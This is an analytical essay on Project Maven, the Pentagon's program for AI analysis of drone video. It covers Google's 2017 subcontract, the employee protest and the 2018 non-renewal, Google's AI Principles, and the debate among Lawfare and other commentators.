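# Lawfare on Project Maven and Google's 2018 withdrawal from the contract

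## Project Maven and Google's part in it, 2017 to early 2018

Project Maven is a Pentagon program, started in April 2017, that initially used artificial intelligence to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google joined that September, and thousands of its employees protested after they learned of its role. In June 2018 the company decided to finish its contract but not seek another. The dispute raised the question of who sets the terms when a private company helps the military, so it was a natural subject for Lawfare, a US publication on national security, law and policy.

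Lawfare began as a blog on September 1, 2010. In its first post, *Welcome to Lawfare* (2010), Benjamin Wittes announced that he, Robert Chesney and Jack Goldsmith would write about the "nebulous zone" where actions to protect the nation meet the nation's laws. Wittes had been an editorial writer at The Washington Post. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, had run the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, and Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, had served on a detention-policy task force under Barack Obama. The Lawfare Institute publishes the site in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Its writers include former officials of both administrations. According to Wikipedia's *Lawfare (blog)*, the journalist Glenn Greenwald has accused it of a "courtier Beltway mentality", and the columnist David Ignatius has praised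 it as unusually fair-minded.

### More video than anyone could watch

By 2017 the US military was filming far more than it could look at. Gregory Allen (2017), an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, described the backlog in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A single drone of the kinds Maven covered produced many terabytes of data a day. A team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of it, and nobody ever looked at most of the footage. The footage could be very useful, because after a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted it and where that person went afterwards. But most of the work consisted of counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into Excel or PowerPoint. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the program,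 said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast conversation with Jon Bateman, that in one case five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot.

Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who directed Maven, told an intelligence conference in 2017 that adding 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude*.

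Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded the program, officially named the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, on April 26, 2017. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work first assigned the team to field technology to "augment or automate" the processing of drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The team had to organize the labeling of data, find the computing power, and fit the resulting software into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. It reported directly to Work every month.

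Project Maven used computer vision, the branch of AI that identifies objects in images. People first tag each object of interest in images from drone footage by hand, for example as a truck or a person. A computer then trains an algorithm on the tagged images, adjusting its internal numbers until its guesses match the human tags closely enough to be useful on new footage. When the trained model runs on video, it processes each frame separately and marks any matches on the screen. The software does nothing more, and an analyst then judges whether it identified the object correctly and decides what, if anything, to do about it.

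Labeling was the laborious part. By December 2017, Allen wrote, people had individually labeled more than 150,000 images, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. It needed that many because the same truck looks different depending on the angle, altitude and resolution of the image. The team also had to build its own clusters of graphics processors because the Pentagon's existing cloud systems weren't designed for AI training. Allen put the project's cost at about $70 million. The Pentagon allocated another $100 million in the spring of 2018, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018).

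Col. Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran the project day to day, described its early goals at a conference in the summer of 2017. The team would start with 38 classes of objects, and Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work as before, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

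### From a white dot to Somalia

Much of what is publicly known about Maven's first months in the field came out years later in Manson's *Project Maven*, a book that draws on more than 200 interviews. Jakub Kraus retold the early history in his Lawfare review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026). Cukor thought of using AI on drone footage while working at the Pentagon. Work liked the idea and asked for a demonstration, so a colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever one specific kind of object appeared. The result was crude, but it impressed Work, who gave formal approval in April 2017.

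Work wanted AI in use by the end of that year, and the team met the deadline by using it in Somalia. Convenience had a lot to do with the choice of country. Manson told Justin Hendrix, in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that the team was making little progress with the military services, that someone on it knew a commander in Somalia, and that a failure there would not "ruffle so many feathers".

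The first algorithms worked badly. Because the model processed each frame separately, it would detect an object in one frame and lose it in the next, so the markers flickered and distracted the people watching. It also marked everything, including objects that didn't interest analysts. The special operators disconnected the software, and Kraus quotes Manson's line that "it may as well have been in a closet".

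The Maven team then sent someone who understood the work of screening drone video to sit with the analysts as free labor and coax them into trying the software again. Some of the adjustments were small. For instance, a solid blob over a person could hide something carried on one shoulder, possibly a weapon, while an outlined box left it visible. The operators gradually found that the software could sometimes help. During one live US raid, it marked someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But Kraus reports that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time.

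That figure covers only the marks the software made, not the real people and vehicles it missed. An attentive analyst can dismiss a false mark at a glance, so a tool with that error rate can still be useful if it occasionally finds the man in the bushes. The same error rate would be alarming if anyone acted on the marks without checking them.

Public accounts at the time were more positive. Within weeks of the first deployment, Allen called Maven's success "frankly incredible" and reported strong praise from its users in military intelligence. CNAS's *The Pentagon is using AI to fight ISIS* (2017) placed the deployment in the Middle East and did not mention Somalia. Shanahan was somewhat more candid. According to International Business Times, he acknowledged that the terrain at a real location differed from the terrain in the training data. The software sometimes mischaracterized an object,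 and analysts then corrected it.

Manson's version deserves more weight than Allen's because she wrote years later and had the testimony of people who were there. Kraus wonders whether insiders sometimes gave her a curated view of the project, but insiders doing that would have left out unflattering details such as the closet and the bushes. Allen was right that the project moved quickly, though. Less than eight months passed between Work's memo and the first use in the field, in a department whose acquisition programs usually take years or decades.

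### What Google signed up for

Cukor wanted Google above any other company. Manson told Hendrix that the colonel first tried DeepMind, Google's best-known AI laboratory, but got no response. Google Brain, another Google research group, showed no interest either, but Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, was interested. Cukor hoped it would provide the algorithms to detect objects in the video and a display to put the results on a digital map, a kind of "Google Earth for war".

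The Intercept reported that Google won the work in September 2017, on 18-month terms ending in March 2019. Google worked through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Northern Virginia, and had no direct contract with the Pentagon. Secrecy was part of the deal, though subcontracting is common in defense work and need not hide anything. In emails that The Intercept obtained, Aileen Black of Google's defense sales team told colleagues that the terms ruled out press releases without mutual consent, and that the Defense Department would not mention Google without Google's approval. Black expected the news to get out eventually and asked whether it would be better to release it "on our terms". Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, feared the story would be "red meat to the media", and Google made no announcement.

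Accounts of the contract's value differ. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told employees in 2018 that it was "only" $9 million. Black's emails of September 2017 put the total deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million of that going to Google over 18 months. The published emails do not explain the gap between $9 million and $15 million. Black also wrote that, as the program grew, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this to mean Google's own expected revenue, but it could as easily refer to the Pentagon's budget for the whole program, of which Google would have had a share.

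On either reading, the first contract was a way for Google to get more Pentagon work. Black tied Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, apparently referring to a ten-year, $10 billion contract that several technology companies sought. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which Black called "priceless". Greene's figure may have been accurate for what Google had signed, but employees could learn little from it about why the company wanted the work.

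According to an internal timeline that The Intercept also obtained, Shanahan visited 50 members of the Google team in October 2017. Days later, a group from Google Cloud traveled to Beale Air Force Base, a major hub for drone pilots, to meet the Air Force analysts who were to begin testing the technology in June 2018. If that schedule held, other vendors probably made the software that the operators in Somalia unplugged.

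Google's ambitions went beyond marking objects. Quartz, citing emails that Gizmodo had obtained, reported that the company pitched a surveillance tool that would let a user click on a building and "see everything associated with it", and follow vehicles, people and crowds across an entire city in close to real time. This is hard to reconcile with Greene's later description of the contract, in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018), as a limited one for "low-res object identification".

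### Labeling images and choosing targets

Gizmodo made Google's role public on March 6, 2018, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018). The article reported that word of the project had spread through the company the previous week from an internal mailing list. A Google spokesperson responded that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) described the same work as helping analysts interpret images from the military's 1,100 drones "to better target bombing strikes" against the Islamic State.

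Both descriptions could fit the same software, because each covers a different stretch of the same process. If the model marks a pickup truck, one analyst might use the mark to warn a patrol that a vehicle is waiting around the bend, while another might use the same mark to follow the truck to a house and pass the location to people planning a strike. C4ISRNET, a military-technology publication, wrote in July 2018 that image analysis can help a unit avoid an ambush or help an attacker find the hour when an enemy camp has too few guards. Allen had seen this difficulty even while praising the project. He wrote that the stakes are low when AI counts cars, but that drone surveillance can also be used to establish whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities and is therefore potentially subject to attack.

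Sources told the Center for Public Integrity that Maven's tags helped analysts narrow their focus on potential targets, but that the algorithms did not select the targets or order strikes.

Google could therefore vouch for its claim that the software "flags images for human review", but not for its claim of "non-offensive uses only", which depended on what the customer did with the software. Greene conceded as much in June 2018, writing that the company "can not control all downstream uses of our technology". Google had also built its Maven software on TensorFlow, an open-source library for machine learning, so once the Pentagon had a trainable algorithm, it could keep refining it as it chose, as C4ISRNET noted.

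The Pentagon's public statements about targeting were also mixed. In his 2017 talk Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", but also that people and computers would work together "to increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". Manson later found that Cukor had pictured a white dot an operator could click on to get a coordinate and target it. She told Hendrix that people involved with Maven said publicly that it had nothing to do with targeting, but she had found in her reporting that targeting was the intention.

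In 2018, Google's employees had the company's assurances but none of that reporting, and they argued over how far to trust the assurances. Google held a debate on Maven three times in one day so that staff in different parts of the world could watch. Greene maintained that the project was not using AI for offensive purposes. Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher at the company and a leader of the opposition to Maven, replied that there was no easy way to distinguish between uses of the software, according to a New York Times report quoted in Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018).

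## The protest, the non-renewal and Google's AI Principles, 2018 to 2019

The staff debate was part of a protest that had been growing since late February 2018, when word of Maven began to spread inside Google. Some employees were outraged that the company would help with drone surveillance at all. Others, Conger and Cameron reported, thought the project raised important ethical questions about machine learning.

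Current and former employees told BNN Bloomberg (2018) that an earlier boycott by nine engineers, the "Group of Nine", was a catalyst for the larger protests. The engineers refused to work on an "air gap", a feature that isolates a customer's computers from other networks and that governments often want for sensitive data. By one account, Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard their objections and said the company would postpone the feature.

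### The letter to Sundar Pichai

The employees made their case in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. More than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed it by April 4, when *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) appeared in The New York Times. Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 signatures in May, and Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported more than 4,000 by June 2. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) gives about 4,000 for April, probably because it combines the later total with the letter's date.

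Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* printed the full letter. The signatories began by declaring that Google "should not be in the business of war". They then responded to Diane Greene's assurances that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. They argued that she had excluded only a narrow set of direct uses, and that once Google had built the software for the military, people there could easily use it to assist in those same tasks.

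Much of the rest concerned trust in Google. The signatories predicted that Maven would "irreparably damage" the company's brand and its ability to compete for talent, at a time when the public already feared biased and weaponized AI. They said Google would be joining the ranks of Palantir, Raytheon and General Dynamics. They also rejected the argument that Google could take part because Microsoft and Amazon were doing so, saying that Google's history, its motto "don't be evil" and its reach into billions of people's lives set it apart. This is a little odd as an ethical argument, since helping with a drone strike is no worse for a search company than for a software company. It makes more sense as a warning about the business, which depends on people trusting Google with their searches and email.

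The signatories made their moral argument in a single sentence: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." They were rejecting the idea that Google was responsible for the software and the Pentagon for whatever followed. They said that helping with military surveillance and "potentially lethal outcomes" was not acceptable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also expected some of the flagged people and objects to become targets. That April, it called the ethical stakes "hefty" even with humans making the later decisions.

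The letter ended with demands that Google cancel the project immediately and "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

Google's management offered other defenses besides the claim that the work was non-offensive. A spokesperson said in April that the technology was "intended to save lives" and to spare people highly tedious work. Google also maintained that it was only providing open-source software, which, as Gizmodo pointed out, the military could keep using even if Google took no money and gave no help. This was the company's weakest argument, because the internal timeline obtained by The Intercept described Google engineers continually working with the military to improve the product, including its user interface. Free access to the software would not have included that help.

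The claim about saving lives is harder to judge. In his Lawfare review, Kraus quotes a Google engineer who had opposed the project: "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." Kraus finds the complaint easy to dispute if taken literally, because software may spot civilians whom human analysts miss. But he says the net effect of automation on civilian deaths is unclear, partly because more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes.

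At a town hall in the second week of April, Greene told employees that Google was drafting ethical principles and would not sign up for anything else like Maven until it had them. She was sorry that the company had taken the contract without any, according to a Defense One article summarized by Meyer (2018) in *Google Is Reportedly Drafting 'Ethical Principles' After Employee Fury*. Some employees left still worried about the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), the cloud contract that Google's sales team had linked to Maven.

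### Resignations and non-renewal

The principles had still not appeared in May, when Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven. Some objected to giving algorithms a part in potentially lethal work, or to Google doing military work of any kind. Others were at least as unhappy with how executives had handled the dispute. They said leaders had become less open about controversial decisions and less interested in hearing objections. One said the company should have dealt with the ethical concerns before it entered the contract. Another had realized that "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google" and wondered why they were still there.

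Gizmodo called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Kelleher (2018) wrote of "dozens" of departures in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, but the reporters with sources inside the company all put the number at around twelve.

Outside Google, more than 700 academics had signed a letter of their own by June 1, according to The Intercept (2018), and the number later passed 1,000. They wanted Google to end the contract, commit not to develop military technologies, and keep the personal data it collects out of military use. The Tech Workers Coalition petitioned Google, IBM and Amazon to stop working with the Defense Department.

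Greene announced the decision on Friday, June 1, at the cloud division's weekly "Weather Report" meeting. She said the 18-month contract would run out in March 2019 and "there will be no follow-on to Maven." Three people described her explanation to Gizmodo, and Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) excerpted Gizmodo's report. Greene told the staff that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had taken the work when it was pursuing military business more aggressively.

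The protest was clearly a large part of the reason Google did not renew the contract. But Greene's reported explanation was about damage to Google. She did not concede that the work was wrong, and six days later she still wrote that "saving lives was the overarching intent". Of the letter's arguments, the one about the brand seems to have influenced management the most.

A Pentagon spokeswoman told The Washington Post that it would not be appropriate to comment on dealings between a prime contractor and its subcontractor (Harwell, 2018, *Google to drop Pentagon AI contract after employee objections*).

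Google did not meet the employees' first demand, which was immediate cancellation. Greene wrote on June 7 that she wanted to be "unequivocal that Google Cloud honors its contracts". Her post was addressed to customers and partners, who would have had reason to worry about a supplier that abandoned a contract midway. Work on Maven therefore continued for another nine months. Google partly met the second demand with a new policy, but the policy covered much less than "warfare technology" and did not mention contractors.

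### What Google said it would not build

Pichai published the AI Principles on Google's blog on June 7. Most of the post consists of seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. The part that answered the protest is a list of four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

1. Technologies that cause or are likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks".
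2. Weapons, along with anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury.
3. AI that collects or uses information for surveillance in ways "violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Anything whose purpose conflicts with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The first item is hardly a ban, because it leaves Google to weigh the benefits against the risks. The second is the firmest. It would certainly rule out a missile guidance system, but it is much less clear whether it would rule out software that labels trucks. Such software has many uses, and Google could say that its principal purpose was to save analysts time, even if some of the labels led to strikes. Google could also say that the software did not "directly" facilitate injury, because an analyst and a commander make decisions between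 a label and a strike. The words "or implementation" broaden the ban, because they could cover a harmless tool that a customer had built into a targeting system, though Google would first have to find out what the customer had built.

The surveillance clause drew the most criticism. Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who organized the academics' letter, told Gizmodo that international norms for drone surveillance, mass surveillance and spying were all still in dispute. He argued in Gizmodo's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons* that Maven, with its ties to drone surveillance and possibly to targeted killing, should have failed the clause's test on some readings. EFF (2018) worried that "accepted" might just mean common, given how many countries spy on the citizens of almost every other country. It wanted Google to name a stricter standard, the Necessary and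 Proportionate Principles, or, preferably, not build AI-assisted surveillance at all.

The phrase "widely accepted principles" has a similar weakness. Rasha Abdul Rahim, a researcher at Amnesty International, asked who decides what is widely accepted. This mattered in practice because governments disagreed widely about military AI in 2018. According to Castelino, 26 countries wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons after a UN meeting that April, while the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel refused to negotiate new law. A company that waits for wide acceptance will get little guidance on the newest weapons, where it probably needs it most.

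A Google representative told The Verge that the company would probably not have joined Project Maven if it had published its AI Principles earlier. According to The Verge's *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons*, the principles would hypothetically have permitted the work because it was "non-offensive", but the representative meant that it was too close for comfort. Several employees doubted that the text would exclude another Maven, and one called it "a hollow PR statement".

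The best textual case against Maven comes from the seventh objective rather than the list of four. In that objective, Google promised to consider how "adaptable to a harmful use" a technology was, and whether the company was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom solution. The employees' letter had described Maven as a "customized AI surveillance engine", which would count against it on both points. But Google had promised only to weigh these factors, so it could still approve a project that did badly on both.

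Amnesty treated the existing contract as the real test of Google's principles. Abdul Rahim's *Why Project Maven is the litmus test for Google's new principles* argued that if Maven contravened the principles, Google had no excuse not to cancel at once, and that if it did not, the principles had "fundamental loopholes". Pichai's list has no exception for work already under way, and Greene wrote that Google would fulfill its remaining obligations in a way "consistent with our AI principles". On her account, the principles allowed at least some work on Maven. Google could reasonably have argued instead that a firm may finish a job it wouldn't take again, but it did not publish that position.

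Google said openly that it would keep other military business. Pichai named cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and said the company would "actively look for more ways" to help. He gave these as examples, so other kinds of work remained possible.

Pichai wrote in the post that the principles were "not theoretical concepts" but "concrete standards" that would govern research and product development and affect business decisions. He also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach". EFF found the document promising on the whole but objected that Google had not committed to independent review, so the public would have to rely on secret internal processes. Asaro thought that what Google did with the principles would matter more than the text. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) recounts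 that Google dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

### JEDI and the end of the contract

The first large business decision came within four months. On October 8, 2018, four days before bids were due, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a planned huge cloud-computing system able to hold classified military data. In June it had told The Verge that it would still pursue the parts of the contract that fit its principles. A spokesperson quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* said that Google "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract were outside its current government certifications.

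A third reason was that the Pentagon meant to give the whole contract to one company, while Google was among the bidders that wanted it split (Detrick, 2018, *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*). Aileen Black, whose emails had celebrated the Maven deal a year earlier, said Google was still "heavily pursuing" contracts that allowed several cloud providers (Edwards, 2018).

This is weak evidence that the principles constrained Google. Google listed them first in its statement, and its concern was reasonable, since a company that stores an army's data can't know everything the army will do with it. But Google lacked the necessary certifications and might well have lost anyway, and citing ethics made it look better than admitting that. (Classified work often requires air-gapped computers, so the Group of Nine may also have contributed to the certification problem.) To show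 that the principles alone could stop a deal, Google would have had to turn down a contract that it was qualified for and otherwise wanted. Detrick also noted a complaint that Google was being inconsistent, because it was still working on Dragonfly, a version of its search engine censored to comply with the Chinese Communist Party's rules.

Sources disagree about when the Maven contract ended. Phys.org, in *Reports* (2018), reported that it would expire at the end of 2019, and Kraus gives only the year. March 2019 is almost certainly right, because Greene named that month to her staff, The Washington Post's source also gave it, and it is 18 months after September 2017.

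Just before the contract expired, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, sent an email about the handover. The Intercept (2019) obtained the email, in which Walker repeated that Google would not renew the contract. He said another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work and use Google's ordinary cloud computing service "to support some workloads". He specified that this covered basic computing and excluded Google's cloud AI services, and said Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. He did not explain in the email which parts of Maven would run on Google's servers or how Google would be paid for them.

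## The lessons Lawfare and other commentators drew in 2018 and 2019

As Google's work on Maven wound down, former officials, academics and defense writers argued about what the dispute meant, but Lawfare published little about it. Diane Greene announced the non-renewal on June 1, 2018, and Lawfare's weekly roundups from June 2 to July 7 include only one item, a single paragraph long, about Google's decision or its new principles.

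### What Lawfare published

On June 8, Paul Rosenzweig wrote in Lawfare's *Bits and Bytes* (2018) that Google had released principles "in the wake of the Maven controversy". He then quoted the opening of Sundar Pichai's post, which is about spam-free email and digital assistants. Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, offered no opinion of the decision and made no recommendations. The same day, Clark (2018) summarized a Wall Street Journal report in *Today's Headlines and Commentary*, Lawfare's daily news digest. Clark wrote that the new policy left room for other military work and that Google was still bidding for the Pentagon's cloud contract.

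The site's writers were covering other subjects that month, including the president's pardon power, the Mueller investigation and several Supreme Court rulings. They also wrote about drone warfare, as a matter for courts and governments. Clark's *The Week that Was* (2018), the roundup of June 16, has items on a lawsuit over the US "kill list" and on whether drone strikes help terrorists recruit. A company may decline to seek a contract, so Google's choice raised no obvious legal question. That may be why Lawfare, which has many lawyers among its contributors, passed over it.

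Lawfare did publish on AI and war in general. *War Machines* (Carvin, 2018), published three weeks after the employees' letter became public, reviewed *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons by Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at CNAS. Carvin did not mention Google or Maven. She was most interested in how complex systems fail. According to one theory she discussed, accidents are inevitable in fast systems with many interacting parts; according to another, organizations can manage the danger through rigorous procedures. Scharre worried that adding rules to make an autonomous system safer could also make it harder to understand and control. Carvin praised him for leaving room for human choice about which tasks to give such systems.

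On June 19 the Lawfare Podcast carried a Brookings panel on AI and security. In August the FBI's former general counsel wrote in a Lawfare article, *Artificial Intelligence* (Baker, 2018), that AI experts were "exceedingly rare and therefore highly valuable". The Pentagon was alarmed at losing Google for much the same reason, but Baker was writing about how to protect American AI from foreign spies.

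### Robert Work and "moral hazard"

Robert Work, who had founded Maven and since left government, was among the protesters' harshest critics. At a Defense One conference in June 2018, he said Google's employees had "created an enormous moral hazard for themselves". In economics, "moral hazard" means that people take risks because someone else will bear the consequences. Work may have meant something similar, that engineers were keeping their consciences clear while soldiers went without useful software. According to OODA Loop, which summarized a Nextgov report of the speech, he argued that Google should also consider the American lives that AI could save.

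The number of lives at stake depended on how much worse Maven would be without Google. The Center for Public Integrity reported that more than a dozen large defense firms had offered to take over the work, so the program was not about to stop. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, said that AI was coming to warfare whatever Google did. If the best engineers refused to help, he said, the Pentagon would pay "somebody who is far less capable" for a worse product, which might lead to mistakes and endanger troops. Jennifer Pahlka of Code for America made a similar point in an essay that NextDraft's *Armed Force Quit* quoted: "Having poor tools doesn't make us fight less; it makes us fight badly."

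Lynch and Pahlka had a good answer to anyone who hoped the protest would keep AI out of war. Their answer is weaker against the employees' letter, which was mainly about what Google itself should be responsible for. Someone who thinks a job is wrong does not usually have to take it because a less skilled person will do it otherwise. Pahlka's claim is also uncertain as a prediction, because better tools can make strikes easier to order.

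Work also asked why employees who objected to Maven had not objected to Google's AI research in China, where a policy of civil-military fusion could give the armed forces access to the results. Gen. Joe Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar complaint that November, saying he had "a hard time" with companies that shared intellectual property in China and then refused to work for the US military. The complaint has some force against Google as a company, but it is a weak defense of Maven, because Google could also have removed the inconsistency by leaving China.

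Work was defending a program he had started, and his consulting firm stood to gain if Silicon Valley and the Pentagon got along. The Intercept's *Former Obama Officials Help Silicon Valley Pitch the Pentagon* reported that he was a principal at WestExec Advisors, which helped technology firms sell to the Defense Department. WestExec had launched as a "strategic partner" of Jigsaw, Google's in-house think tank, but this did not make it an adviser to Google on Maven. Michèle Flournoy, one of WestExec's founders, said Google was not a client "yet", and Jigsaw described the relationship as sharing information.

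Other critics thought the withdrawal would weaken the country. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called Google's employees gifted but "profoundly ignorant" in *Google Searching for Moral High Ground in the Wrong Places* and warned that staying out of military work might make future wars likelier and costlier. That might be true of a contest with China or Russia, but it is harder to apply to Maven in 2018, when it mainly sorted drone video from campaigns against militant groups.

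A more sympathetic reply had appeared that spring in *Google Employees' Ire Over DoD's AI Work*, published by Just Security, which is separate from Lawfare but covers similar ground. The writer, a former national security official who had worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense but not on Maven, called the letter a "refreshing departure" from Silicon Valley's amoral streak. The writer then asked the signatories whether the government wasn't obliged to use AI if it could reduce human error in intelligence, and so perhaps civilian casualties.

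The former official also thought the employees' protest was too narrow. Presidents and military leaders decide when to use force, and Americans had never built a broad coalition to question the powers presidents gained after the September 11 attacks. The article therefore recommended that people debate the wars themselves and that technologists help write the policy and law that govern military AI.

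This is a better argument than Work's because it addresses who orders strikes. But Google's employees had a lot of influence over Google and very little over Congress, so it made sense for them to start with their employer, and they were free to press Congress as well.

### How close Maven was to an autonomous weapon

Scharre told Harshaw (2018), in the Bloomberg interview *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn't Here Yet*, that Maven essentially used AI to process drone imagery so that people could understand it. He said the military values drones mainly for watching places over long periods, although the public associates them with drone strikes.

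Carvin explained in her review that an autonomous weapon can find a target, decide to engage it and attack without human intervention. Maven's software did only part of the first task, finding targets. A former Google employee told the Center for Public Integrity that when colleagues heard "drones", they thought of automatic target recognition and then, "pretty quickly", of targeted killing. Scharre's description was a useful correction for anyone who believed Google was building an autonomous weapon.

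Although Maven was not an autonomous weapon, its software may have helped the military choose whom to kill. Scharre himself said that drones spend their time "following people and mapping terrorist networks", and a military that follows someone for weeks may be deciding whether to strike. A person could object to helping with that decision without believing that Maven was an autonomous weapon.

Peter Asaro wrote the academics' open letter with Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee. According to Gizmodo, the signatories wanted Google to end its Maven work and support a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons. In *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped*, a Guardian op-ed, Asaro asked whether Google should contribute to programs that "advance the development of autonomous weapons". He noted that the Pentagon planned to extend Maven to cameras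 able to view entire towns.

Any weapon that picks its own human targets needs software to recognize people, so engineers who improve that software for analysts also improve a component such a weapon could use. But plenty of harmless products rely on the same component, and somebody would still have to decide to remove the analyst and the commander. A 2012 Pentagon policy also required three senior officials to review a weapon system before anyone could program a computer to initiate deadly action, and they had not yet been asked to review one.

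The Pentagon's policy required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons that use AI but did not define the phrase, and officials told the Center for Public Integrity that it caused confusion inside the Pentagon. The Trump administration had been discussing how to clarify for military engineers that the policy did not ban autonomy, but the dispute over Maven halted that discussion, at least for a time. So Asaro was right that people in the Pentagon wanted to go further than labeling images, though this does not show that they meant to use Maven's software to do it.

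Asaro's argument was weaker when he suggested that Google's technology for Maven was "potentially" built in part on the personal data it collects. He gave no evidence for this in the op-ed, and the known training material was drone footage that people had labeled for the purpose. His broader point about trust did not depend on this claim. Google holds the email, photos and location records of people all over the world, and he thought that helping one country's armed forces dominate fell short of what it owed them.

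A treaty would have had its own problems. Carvin recounted Scharre's experience of the UN talks, where governments could not agree on what "meaningful human control" meant. Scharre had also observed that no country defended removing humans entirely from decisions to use lethal force, and Carvin thought this might be a place to start.

### Secrecy, staff and outside review

Some of the employees who resigned drew a lesson about how Google had treated its staff. Google had kept its part in Maven quiet, and most employees learned of it from colleagues or the press. The Just Security article's description of Maven as "largely happening in the open" was fair only for the Pentagon's side of the program. One former employee described a division between people who answer to shareholders and want Pentagon money, and "the rank and file who have to build the things" and feel complicit.

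Openness would not necessarily have prevented the protest. Some signatories objected to any military work, and an announcement in September 2017 might just have started the argument six months sooner. But Google could have heard the objections before it had a contract to honor, and no one could have accused managers of hiding the work.

VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2018) treated the outcome as proof that tech workers have power when they take a stand. Google's workers clearly had some in 2018, since they could change what their company sold. But the Pentagon could still buy from other companies. According to a New York Times passage quoted in NextDraft, Amazon and Microsoft had pursued Pentagon contracts aggressively "without pushback from their employees".

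The independent review that EFF wanted would have been a check that did not depend on staff finding things out. Military secrecy makes such a review difficult, because outside reviewers would need clearances to see what the Pentagon did with the software and might still not learn about later uses. But they could have examined what Google itself knew, including the contract terms and the emails about future revenue. Those emails would have given them good reason to question Greene's $9 million figure.

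### How the Pentagon responded

Google's withdrawal caused frustration and even anger inside the Pentagon, according to five people who spoke to the Center for Public Integrity. "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative," officials wrote in an internal memo sent to about 50 colleagues on June 28, 2018. They warned that the department had to win the "hearts and minds" of the experts it needed. Officials worried mainly about access to talent, because many of the best AI experts worked at technology companies that did not need the Pentagon's business. They also believed that China could conscript its experts, while the United States had to persuade its own.

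The Center for Public Integrity described two initiatives as attempts to soften AI engineers' opposition. One was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a new office to oversee the military's AI work. The dates don't support the idea that Google's withdrawal led to this office, since VentureBeat reported on June 1, the day news of the non-renewal broke, that plans for it and for an expansion of Maven had become known earlier that week. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018) reported that the office was formally announced in late June and would take over Maven. CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown* reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, later said a Pentagon advisory board he chaired had "a little bit of a role in suggesting and promoting" the office.

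No direct evidence shows that officials had the employees' April letter in mind when they drew up the plans, though they may have. The dispute more likely affected how they presented the center. Shanahan, Maven's director, was to run it, yet its first major initiative was using AI in search and rescue after natural disasters. "Our goal is to save lives," said Brendan McCord in October. He was one of the architects of the Pentagon's AI strategy.

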